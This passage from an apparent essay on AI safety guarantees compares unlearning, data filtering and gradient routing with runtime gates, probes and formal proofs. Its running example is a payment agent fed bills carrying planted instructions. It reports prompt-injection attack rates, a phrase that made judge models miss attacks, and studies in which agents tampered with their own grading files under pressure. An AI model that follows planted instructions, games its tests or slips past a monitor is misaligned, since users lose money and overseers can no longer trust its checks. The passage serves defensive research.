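Later work mostly agrees that unlearning hides more than it removes. In one experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model stopped answering questions about fictitious authors mainly because it had lost the standard wording of the answers. When the prompt included that wording, the model usually supplied the right name. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) assigns most methods that use gradients to adjust the weights to its lowest level, behavioural suppression, which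 holds only under ordinary prompts. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that stronger suppression alone need not mean better removal.

### Identical outputs, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025; a different Lee) tested whether perfectly unlearning a capability in a model's outputs also removes the capability itself. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A similar experiment, which removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

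They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. All three models produced nearly the same outputs, so the difference in learning speed must have come from what the bilingual model's weights already contained.

This limits what researchers can conclude from comparing outputs. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) scores unlearning methods by how far a model's outputs diverge from those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. On a benchmark of fictitious authors, the divergence was 0.7 to 1.2 for methods that suppress answers and about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the model's earlier behaviour. A large divergence suggests poor unlearning, but the bilingual model shows that a small one does not prove removal.

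Training one network to copy another's outputs is known as distillation. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that distilling a model into a fresh network after unlearning transferred its visible behaviour but left much of the hidden ability behind. In some tests, the new network relearned almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Training a fresh network is expensive, however, so they also tried partly damaging the old weights and then repairing them by distillation:

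θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_old + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how far the new weights move from the old ones. A larger α slowed relearning but made the repair take more computation. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computation. The method also slowed relearning in a model with 2 billion parameters, but that model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by almost 5%. Lee, Foote and colleagues think they used too little text to repair it fully.

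### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can avoid the problem of removing unwanted material from a model by never teaching it that material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They measured harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

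They then trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, an added safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics. The same text did not raise the filtered models' scores.

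On the original multiple-choice test, a model could appear to have knowledge it lacked, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they added a version of the test that did not show the options together.

A relearning test needs a comparison model trained on perfectly filtered data. The amount of training that model needs to learn the missing material shows how much it takes to reverse real absence, and that amount can be small. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100 for someone who already has suitable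 data.

Maiwald and colleagues tested data exclusion in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and the effects of mutations in them. The loss was greater in larger models, much as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found for language models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

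O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data may be harder to obtain than the computing power. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But that protection depends on how scarce the data is, and filtering a model cannot keep it scarce.

Any measurement of how much training a model needs for relearning is also an upper bound, since a better method might need less. *DETER* (2026), which studies suppression during pretraining, notes that earlier safeguards proved substantially less durable than reported when tested with stronger fine-tuning. It therefore optimises the fine-tuning before measuring how much a model needs to match an unfiltered one. Slow relearning can also mislead, because some safeguards are designed to slow fine-tuning without removing anything. When Deeb and Roger tested one of these with a wider search of training settings, accuracy returned to the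 level of the original model.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering requires developers to find the unwanted documents, and they will miss some. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to reduce the harm from these misses by directing what a model learns about a topic into a chosen set of parameters that developers can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only those parameters. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

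They then measured how much biology text each model needed to match a model trained on everything.

| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved parameters | 92 million |

About 137 million of the 3.7 billion training tokens (3.7%) were biology text. The model that had undergone unlearning needed only about a tenth of that amount, while the models in the bottom two rows needed about two thirds. By the relearning test, unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge, and deleting the reserved parameters had removed about as much of it as strict filtering did.

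Mislabelled documents did little damage. In a separate test that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 1 million tokens. The unlabelled text had mostly changed the reserved parameters, even though nothing forced it to. But these models had at most 254 million parameters, and the tests measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks.

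*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to behaviour learned from rewards, which is closer to the payment agent's case. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, the training step changes only a removable add-on to the model, at double strength to keep the overall training pressure the same. The method still depends on what the detector catches, so it needs the same independent check for harm.

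### What a probe can miss

Unlike relearning tests, which change the model, a probe only reads its internal activity. If a probe can predict on new examples whether the user named a recipient, the activity contains that information. This does not show that the model uses the information, and a powerful probe may have learned to do the task itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a check for the second problem, which is to compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task.

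Even a sound positive result would be hard to interpret for the payment agent. An agent that reliably avoids paying strangers has to distinguish them from named recipients, just as an agent that wanted to pay them would. Finding that distinction inside the model therefore does not show that the agent has a suppressed tendency to make forbidden transfers. Jain and colleagues' probes could still detect twists in the models trained not to write them, but a model also has to recognise a twist in order to avoid writing one.

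A negative result is weaker still. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the asymmetry formally. Let φ(s) be the model's internal activity in situation s, and p(φ(s)) the probe's reading of it. Then

if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

Suppose a probe reads the model's activity on an ordinary bill and on one with a planted instruction. If the readings differ, the activity must differ too. But the activity may also differ in some way that the probe discards, so identical readings rule out a difference only if the probe loses none of the information in the activity.

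Probes sometimes miss information that a model has. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model could choose competently between two actions, but a probe meant to read related information from its activity was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline with no access to the activity. A later check found that the probe's design had made it insensitive to the identity of the labels it was supposed to predict. Deeb and Roger also caution that probes read activity, not weights, so they can miss knowledge that the current input does not bring into use. Probes on models treated with one unlearning method had low accuracy, although other researchers had extracted the knowledge from such models.

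A causal intervention can sometimes detect what a probe misses. Researchers change the model's internal activity and observe whether its output changes, as Lee, Bai and colleagues did by subtracting toxic vectors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which this worked for 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where three methods of reading the answer from the activity had all failed. But an intervention that has no effect does not prove absence either, since another part of the network may do the same job.

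Researchers can make a negative result more informative by planting a signal of known strength in the model's activity and checking that the probe detects it, much as they would test a gate by replaying a known positive. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) uses such a control and explains that it rules out only natural signals of a similar form and strength. Relearning tests avoid some of these problems because researchers do not need to know where or how the model stores the behaviour.

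### Knowledge that returns from outside

Even if the weights contain no trace of some knowledge, someone can supply it while the model is running. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models 1,000 questions on the filtered topics, with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Models with circuit breaking still struggled, but every safeguard failed when the researchers combined further training with the passages. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model may also regain dangerous capabilities through search tools, which limits what training alone can guarantee.

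O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give the model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, its ability to use supplied knowledge can even be an advantage, because the company could give only trusted users access to a sensitive database. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness and recommend it as one of several layers of protection.

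These replies concern a user looking for dangerous knowledge. They help less with the payment agent, because the attacker's bill already supplies the account number, the amount and a reason to pay. The agent only has to be able to make a transfer, which its job requires, and to follow the instruction.

Filtering may not remove that willingness. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on data from which toxic and harmful text had been filtered were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not for propensities that don't require such knowledge, such as complying with harmful requests. If they are right, any agent that can pay Anna Berg in response to a typed request will also be able to pay a stranger in response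 to a planted one. Training can make the agent rarely propose such a payment, but a guarantee would have to come from limits on its tools and permissions.

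## Exclusion by construction, and what its proofs cover

An engineer can limit the payment agent at four points: when the policy picks an action, when the system gives the agent its tools, when untrusted text reaches the agent, and just before an action takes effect. Some of these limits prevent the agent from proposing a transfer to a stranger, while others only prevent the transfer from taking effect.

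### Masking the choice

A mask removes forbidden options before the policy selects one, so the policy cannot propose them. A language model writes one token at a time, and the software around it can set the probability of any token to zero. For the recipient field, the software could list the people the user has named and allow only tokens that continue a name on the list. If the only name beginning with "Anna" is Anna Berg, the model can only follow "Anna" with "Berg". It cannot write a stranger's name in that field, whatever a bill contains.

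The mask has to leave the agent a way to pay nobody. In the earlier masking example, the policy scored Anna Berg 2, the landlord 1 and a stranger 3. With the stranger masked out, the agent always pays one of the other two, even if the only reason to pay anyone was a planted instruction. Adding a "pay nobody" option with a score of 0 helps little, because the agent would choose it only 9% of the time. A gate placed after the policy would have blocked the transfer to the stranger, and no money would have been sent. With the mask, the agent pays a permitted recipient instead, and there is no record that the policy favoured the stranger.

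For a robot, the mask also has to predict which actions are safe. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the guarantee relies on a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the system and its surroundings. Without such a model, engineers cannot use provably safe methods. The payment rule needs only a list of names.

### Withholding tools and permissions

An agent with no transfer tool cannot transfer money. The model may still write a call to the missing tool, especially if a planted instruction names it, but the call fails because there is no program to run. Withholding a tool therefore excludes the effect, but it excludes the proposal only if a mask also limits which tool names the model can write. Permissions work the same way. If the agent's bank credentials only allow it to read the account, it can request a transfer, but the bank will refuse.

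Removing a tool also blocks permitted actions when they share that tool with forbidden ones. AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks and planted instructions, includes a defence that selects a set of tools for each task. When Yu and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks during their work on NOMOS, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.5% to 11.8%. But the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 58.3%, because the filter removed tools that those tasks needed.

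Progent, another of the tested systems, sets finer permissions. A language model reads each request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. The attack success rate fell to 5.6%, and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks when there was no attack. All 16 attacks that still succeeded involved requests that did not name the recipient's account, such as "pay the bill, like last month", so rules derived from those requests could not specify the recipient.

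### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the text an agent reads from the decision about what to do. Suppose the user asks the payment agent to pay the December bill. One model reads only this request and writes a short program that opens the bill, extracts the account number and amount, and makes one transfer. Another model, which has no tools, reads the bill and returns the two values. A sentence planted in the bill cannot add another transfer, because the model that reads it cannot write steps into the program. CaMeL therefore prevents planted text from causing the agent to propose extra actions.

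This design does not exclude a wrong recipient, since the account number still comes from the bill, which an attacker may have changed. CaMeL records where each value came from, so a check before the transfer can refuse a recipient that came from an untrusted document. The check prevents only the transfer, not the agent's attempt to make it. The design suits tasks whose steps are clear before the agent reads anything. It does not suit a request to follow whatever instructions are in a supplier's letter, because the letter then has to influence the steps.

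Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for some models. The task completion rate fell by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. In the main configuration, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

### Checking the effect

The last point at which designers can intervene is after a system proposes an action and before the action takes effect. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a simulated two-armed spacecraft to catch tumbling debris. The spacecraft was supposed to fly up to the debris, but a policy could learn to grab it from a distance and pull it in. Penalties can make this shortcut less rewarding without ruling it out. The researchers therefore multiplied every arm command by a factor that shrinks as the distance to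 the debris grows, so the arms hardly move until the debris is close.

The policy can still output a command to reach out too early, but the limit prevents the arms from carrying it out. The finished policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials. When Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues removed the limit but kept the matching reward terms, the grasp stayed reliable. It became unreliable only when they removed both. The reward terms alone were therefore enough in the trials they ran, and the limit also protects against whatever the policy might do outside those trials.

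### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, sets out which rules a gate on an agent's tools can enforce. For each proposed action, the gate may allow it, block it or substitute another. It has to decide before the action happens, because many actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Ray gives three definitions:

- A gate is sound if, for every possible sequence of proposals, the actions carried out never break the rule.
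- It is transparent if it leaves every action unchanged whenever the whole sequence of proposals obeys the rule.
- It is effective if it is both sound and transparent.

An effective gate is both sound, so that it protects the user, and transparent, so that it doesn't obstruct an agent that follows the rule. It can't achieve both by blocking every payment, which would make it useless, or by allowing every payment, which would offer no protection.

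Ray proves that an effective gate exists for a rule exactly when two conditions hold. The rule must be a safety property, so that every violation happens at an identifiable point. The gate must also be able to work out, from the actions so far and the facts available to it, whether the next action would complete a violation. (The result excludes a rule that no sequence of actions could satisfy.)

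A daily spending cap meets both conditions. Suppose the payment agent may send each recipient at most 500 euros a day, and the gate keeps a running total for each recipient. If the agent proposes 300 euros for Anna Berg and then 250, the gate allows the 300 and blocks the 250, which would bring the total to 550. A later payment of 150 passes because the blocked payment doesn't count toward the total, which rises only to 450. The gate can also enforce the rule "Send nothing after the user withdraws permission."

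Ray's gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to decide on each payment before it knows whether a confirmation will come. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was about to confirm. A mechanism that could hold payments until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but this gate has to decide at once. Allowing it to substitute other actions does not help. An operator can avoid the difficulty by requiring a confirmation before each payment instead, which is a safety property.

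Ray also proves that no program can always tell whether a set of rules could ever block anything, if the rules are written in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Rules in that language can imitate any computer program, so the question is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. The question can be answered in a narrower language, where counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. That language can still express spending caps and withdrawn permissions. An operator who stays within it can check whether a gate has never fired because its rules could never block anything.

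### Rules that need a judgement

These guarantees assume that the gate has correct facts. A program can look up whether a recipient is on a list, but a rule against emailing personal information to strangers usually relies on another language model to recognise personal information, and that model makes mistakes.

Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short AgentDojo instructions, 97 from users and 35 from attackers. The method set each judge's threshold so that it should miss no more than a chosen share of the attacks. With a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything. With a target of 10%, one judge, Gemma 2 9B, missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. The tests left out the conversation surrounding each instruction, so a judge with more context might do better. Adding one 16-token phrase to the text the judges read also made 8 of 11 miss more attacks,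 raising their miss rates by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Blocking also changes what an agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. A test with the gate off therefore cannot show how an agent will respond to being blocked. In 389 paired runs with a real gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. The gate helped overall, but it also set off some failures.

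### A gate around an agent that keeps learning

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes gates for agents that keep learning after deployment. The operator fixes a ceiling, the set of effects the agent may have, such as editing ordinary source code. The gate works out what each proposed action would do and allows it only if every effect lies within the ceiling. It ignores the label the agent gives the action, so an edit to a test file counts as tampering with a test even if the agent calls it a routine update.

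Qin and colleagues prove that over n checks

Pr(any executed effect exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

Here δ_A(n) is the probability that the gate misjudges an action's effect at least once and allows something forbidden. δ_impl is the probability that something bypasses the gate's code, and δ_hash is the probability that someone replaces the operator's rules without detection. The bound contains no term for what the agent has learned, but it requires that the learned parts of the system cannot alter the ceiling, the gate or the store of signatures that authorise changes.

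Qin and colleagues gave two language models small programming tasks. Each task had a faulty source file and a failing check, and the models were repeatedly pressured to make the check pass. An agent could fix the fault or tamper with the file that graded its work. The researchers counted forbidden proposals before the gate acted. Mistral 7B made them in 27% of runs and Qwen2.5 7B in 31%, and each model made them in all 12 runs of its hardest task. With the gate on, no forbidden effect was carried out. Without it, every forbidden edit went through, although none of this tampering got a model past the check.

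The agents tried to tamper with their own tests in more than a quarter of runs, but an auditor who saw only the effects would have found zero violations. Qin and colleagues present that zero as a property of the gate's construction, not as an estimate. It therefore holds only as far as the gate classifies effects correctly, which they tested separately with 32 attempts to get a forbidden effect past it. A gate that looked for forbidden names or stated intentions let through 75% of them, and two stronger versions let through 50% and 25%. The strongest, which also followed what a program did as it ran, let none through. By the rule of three, zero out of 32 independent attempts would still allow a miss rate of about 9%, and a real attacker would choose the attempts most likely to succeed. Qin and colleagues also note that no method can soundly check the effects of every possible program.

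The gate protected the system without making the agents more capable. On one task, Qwen found the honest fix in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it, but on each model's hardest task, the model never found it with or without the gate.

Qin and colleagues also gave three models a memory of past refusals, to see whether they would stop proposing new kinds of forbidden actions. The rate of forbidden proposals fell from 34% to zero for Mistral, from 43% to 26% for Qwen and from 55% to 43% for Phi-3.5. With only seven test tasks per model, these differences could be due to chance. A memory that paired refusals with the wrong reasons worked as well or better, so the models probably learned a broad caution about certain effects rather than a precise rule. The experiment does show how learned avoidance and structural exclusion can operate together, since the memory changed how often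 the gate had to act but the gate's guarantee never depended on the memory being right.

### From a written policy to working rules

A sound gate needs rules to enforce, and NOMOS derives them from an ordinary policy document. It uses a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules. The model does this five times, and a program checks each candidate before a majority vote. The finished gate contains no language model. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot get past it by claiming that the user has approved a payment.

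The checks were needed. For a simulated airline's customer service, the model produced 79 candidates, and the program repaired or rejected 29 that could not work as written. In a simulated shop, the clause "authenticate the user first" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on another set of candidates, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

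A rule can pass these checks and still differ from the policy it came from. The table gives three examples.

| Written policy | Rule in the gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | Block payment requests while a bill is overdue | Refused 47 of 49 requests in runs that had succeeded |
| Basic economy flights cannot be modified, but the cabin class can change | Block every flight update for basic economy | Refused cabin upgrades that the policy permits |
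| Create only calendar events whose details the user requested | Allow an event if the user requested any change at all | Allowed an attacker's event after the user had asked for an email |

Yu and colleagues caught the faulty payment-request rule before using it by replaying old conversations and counting how often each rule would have refused a call in a successful run. The fault in the airline rule was harder to see because the separate, handwritten rules they used to measure violations contained the same mistake. Those rules counted permitted cabin changes as violations, so they could not show that the gate was too strict.

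Even with these faults, the gates reduced the share of booking and order changes that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 were of two clauses for which the gate had no rule, so its log would not have recorded them.

### A learned policy with a proof

The guarantees so far come from outside the learned policy, but one can also prove facts about the policy itself, at least for a small network and a bounded set of inputs.

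Take an invented controller that has learned how fast a robot may move towards an obstacle. Its inputs are the distance d in metres and the load w, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. Training has produced this network:

h₁ = max(0, 2d − 0.2w)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − d)

v = 0.9h₁ − 0.4h₂ + 0.05

The safety rule is that the speed v must not exceed 1 metre per second within half a metre of the obstacle. For d between 0 and 0.5 and any permitted load, 2d − 0.2w lies between −0.2 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. In the same range, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The speed is greatest when h₁ is as large as possible and h₂ as small as possible, which gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 × 0 + 0.05, or 0.95. The network therefore obeys the rule for every distance and load in the range, including the values that even a million test runs would leave untested.

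This controller learned to avoid excessive speed, and a proof guarantees that it stays within the limit. A gate behind it that enforced the same limit would therefore never fire. But the proof covers only these particular weights. If further training changed 0.9 to 1.1, the highest speed would be 1.15 and the rule would no longer hold. A gate would still enforce the limit after that change, which is the difference between structural exclusion and a verified policy. The proof also concerns the distance the network receives, so a faulty sensor could still lead to a collision.

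The method is hard to extend to a language model. Propagating ranges this way treats each hidden value as if it could take its worst value independently of the others, so in a deep network the ranges can become too wide to prove the rule even when it holds. More fundamentally, nobody can describe "every bill that contains a planted instruction" as a range of numbers. For the payment agent, proving something about the few lines of code in its gate is much easier.

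### How a proof states its scope

Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce, which makes verified gates more practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. The project with Theorem turned such tests into proofs, and in the process Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

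EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 test programs, each of which calls a library in a particular way. The proofs show that each program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.

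Within those limits, the result is far stronger than a clean test record. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ inputs of exactly ten bytes, and testing them at a billion a second would take about 38 million years. The proofs cover all of these and every longer input up to the length limit. They give no assurance outside those limits, such as when an application calls the same library in a way that none of the test programs does. An image-decoding library could also return the wrong picture every time and still satisfy the theorem, provided it exited normally.

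Later work can extend such limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about an entire Linux process on the far more common x86 type of processor. Proofs about the finished machine code also remove the need to trust the compiler that produced it.

It matters little that a language model wrote the proofs, because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small proof checker will reject any nonsense the model invents. But the checker does not test whether the theorem was the right one to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification and the model of the system. They write for a company that sells verification, but NOMOS supports their point, since its checks removed rules that could not work but let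 through rules that did not match the policy.

### Harm that the rules allow

A gate can correctly enforce a rule that fails to prevent harm. In one NOMOS test, the user asked the agent to email a particular address, and a planted instruction led the agent to send the user's passport and credit card numbers to the same address. The compiler and the gate both worked correctly, but the written policy banned sending such details only to addresses the user had not named.

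Steps that are acceptable one by one can also cause harm in combination. Qin and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read a secret file and to send data over the network. If it does one and then the other, it can leak the secret. A gate that checks each step against a list would allow both. Their gate can refuse the combination, but only because somebody included the movement of secret data to the network as a separate effect.

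Repeated payments raise a similar problem. In 11 of 140 trials with Llama 3.3 70B as the banking agent, the exemption for recipients in the account's history let through payments that an attacker had ordered. These payments totalled $41,250, including four instalments of $10,000 each. A daily cap of $10,000 per recipient, which Ray's results show to be enforceable, would have stopped three of the four instalments if they all fell on the same day.

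An attacker may also be able to change the facts that a gate relies on. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could send the user a small payment to appear in the history and so qualify for the same exemption. AgentDojo's attackers cannot create transactions, so no test covered this route. In another case, nobody had tampered with the facts, but the gate mistook the number 1 in a user's numbered list for a file name and allowed the agent to delete file 1.

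Later changes can undo a guarantee without anyone noticing. NOMOS checks that each rule reads a field its tool has, but only when it compiles the rules. If a bank later renamed "recipient" to "payee", the banking rule against unknown recipients would have no field to read and would stop blocking transfers. Its activation count would fall to zero, as it would if the agent had improved.

Qin and colleagues' system computes a short code from the operator's rules each time it starts, and any change to the rules changes the code. The system can tighten its own rules freely, but it needs the operator's signature to permit anything new, even if the same update forbids something else. This stops the agent from widening its own permissions, but it does not stop an operator from signing a bad update or a bank from renaming a field.

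### Whether the guarantees cover enough

Qin and colleagues argue that structural guarantees let an operator rely on something anyone can check instead of trusting the agent to behave well. The strongest support for their argument is that the guarantee carries over to a different model. When Yu and colleagues put a second, unrelated model behind the same three banking rules, the gate again refused every attempt at the attacker's action. Training results give no comparable reason to expect them to hold for the next model.

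The objection is that code can check only a small part of what people care about. A gate on tool calls doesn't control what an agent tells the user. In the NOMOS travel tests, four of the five successful attacks worked by getting the agent to recommend a hotel. Many other rules, such as those about personal information, need a fallible judge. Even when a program can check a rule, the rule may block much of the agent's ordinary work. In a simulated office chat, NOMOS stopped every attack but reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 90.5% to 14.3%. Much of the legitimate work there involved people, channels and links that the agent had found by reading messages, which is also how a planted target reaches the agent.

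In banking, the same approach reduced task completion much less. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks with the gate and 79.2% without the gate, a difference that could be chance because there were only 16 different tasks. Users usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before, so the rule seldom gets in the way. The objection is therefore right about office messaging but largely wrong about who receives a payment. The approach's usefulness depends on whether a program can recognise the harm from facts an attacker cannot alter, and whether ordinary work can stay within the rule.

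Even in banking, the guarantee covers only part of the job. A sound gate on recipients would justify letting the payment agent work without a person approving each one. It would not detect that Anna Berg's bill was for the wrong amount, or that the user had already paid it. Rules could catch some of these mistakes, such as a second payment with the same invoice number, but for the rest the user still depends on what the agent has learned.

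## Records from systems in use

Tests and proofs cover only the conditions someone chose in advance. The payment agent's operating log covers bills from real suppliers and attackers, and far more of them than most tests include. It can also contain combinations that no tester thought of, such as a supplier changing banks in the same week that a fraudster impersonates that supplier.

An operating log doesn't control for other changes that affect how often the gate triggers. Suppose the gate blocked 40 transfers in March and none in April. In between, the developer updated the model, the user's email provider began filtering out fraudulent bills, and an engineer changed the gate's settings. Any of these could explain the fall. The operator doesn't know what the old model would have done in April, or how many of April's bills contained a planted instruction.

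Operators can introduce a new model gradually, giving it to a random half of the accounts and keeping the old model on the rest as a control group, with the same gate behind both. If only the old model still triggers the gate, the new model explains the difference. If neither does, the cause is probably in the bills or the gate.

### A release gate that had nothing to count

Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a gate that approved software for about two weeks without running all its checks. The gate was part of a release pipeline, the series of automatic steps that new software goes through before release. It tested a set of detectors that search stored sensor readings for particular conditions. Its rule for false alarms was

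pass if the number of failed cases in R is 0

where R is the set of cases that produced a result. On the run that Jeon examined, one database was not ready, so every case that read it ended in an error. The gate marked those cases "unavailable" and left them out of R. They included both of its checks for false alarms, so R was empty, the number of failures was zero, and the gate passed.

Another rule checked whether the detectors' results were consistent, and failed a build only if the combined answer was "false". If no case ran, the combined answer was a marker meaning "no answer", so the build would pass this rule too. In the recorded run, six of the eight consistency cases ran, and nothing in the result showed that two were missing. The only sign of trouble was that the gate finished in 48 seconds, because it had skipped much of its work.

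Jeon's fix reports coverage alongside the verdict. The repaired gate calculates how many cases should run from the case definitions and compares that with how many did. If any are missing, the verdict is "unable to determine", which stops the release as a violation would. The next build failed because it ran only six of the eight cases, the same six that had been passing for two weeks. Jeon also recommends testing every such gate with an input on which nothing runs. Jeon anonymised the system, so outsiders cannot check the history, but anyone can confirm that the original rule passes an empty set.

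Full coverage shows that the checks ran, but it doesn't show that they would catch anything. Separate work on the same detectors found that one was triggering by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. The repaired gate would still have passed if that detector had stopped detecting its target.

Jeon proposes that anyone who reports a count of zero refusals should say what kind of zero it is:

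| Kind of zero | Meaning | In the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unviolated | The gate applied its rule and nothing broke it | No proposed transfer broke the gate's rule |
| Unreachable | No possible input could break the rule | The policy can only choose from a menu of named recipients |
| Unexecuted | The gate never applied its rule | The gate was switched off, or no transfer reached it |

When a safety gate has never triggered and no violations are on record, the policy may be avoiding the harm or only its detection. Jeon writes that analysis can settle, without running anything, whether a gate is unreachable, but Ray's proof shows that no program can do this for every rule language.

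A gate that applies several checks in order needs a separate record for each. Jeon misread the record of a four-stage check that had refused data only at the first stage. Jeon took the zeros at the later stages as evidence that the refused data would have passed one of them, but that data had never reached those stages. Similarly, if the payment gate checks a daily spending cap before it checks the recipient, it may record a large transfer to a stranger only as a breach of the cap. The recipient check could then record no refusals even in a month with many attacks.

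### Removing a gate that duplicated other tests

A gate can also run properly and still contribute little. In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) explains why he removed such a gate from Zabriskie, a software project he builds with AI agents. Every code change needed a permit stating which files it could alter, how risky it was, and which tests supported it. For riskier changes, the gate also required a fresh record of those tests and ran them again.

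In about a hundred automated runs over about a week, the gate reported a failure four times. Each time, one of the listed tests had failed, and the project's ordinary test jobs had failed on the same change for the same reason. The gate found no changes outside their declared scope and no breaches of its risk rules. Whenever the main version of the code was updated, an unfinished change needed a new test record, which could happen five or six times in a busy week.

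The record supports Meiklejohn's decision to drop the repeated tests. The ordinary jobs checked the same changes, so he had a comparison that operating logs usually lack. The evidence about the scope check is weaker. Zero violations in 100 independent runs would still be compatible with a violation rate of 3%, and these runs were not independent, since several could belong to one change. The permit's author also declared its scope, so an agent could avoid a violation by declaring a scope wide enough to cover whatever it had changed. Submitting a deliberately out-of-scope change would have shown whether the check still worked.

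Meiklejohn asks of any gate whether it catches failures that other checks miss, and whether running it is less of a burden than the failures it prevents. By that standard, the same absence of triggers would not justify removing the payment agent's gate. Looking up a recipient takes a fraction of a second, a single wrong transfer that goes through can cost thousands of euros, and there may be no other check to stop it.

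### Why idle safety equipment needs testing

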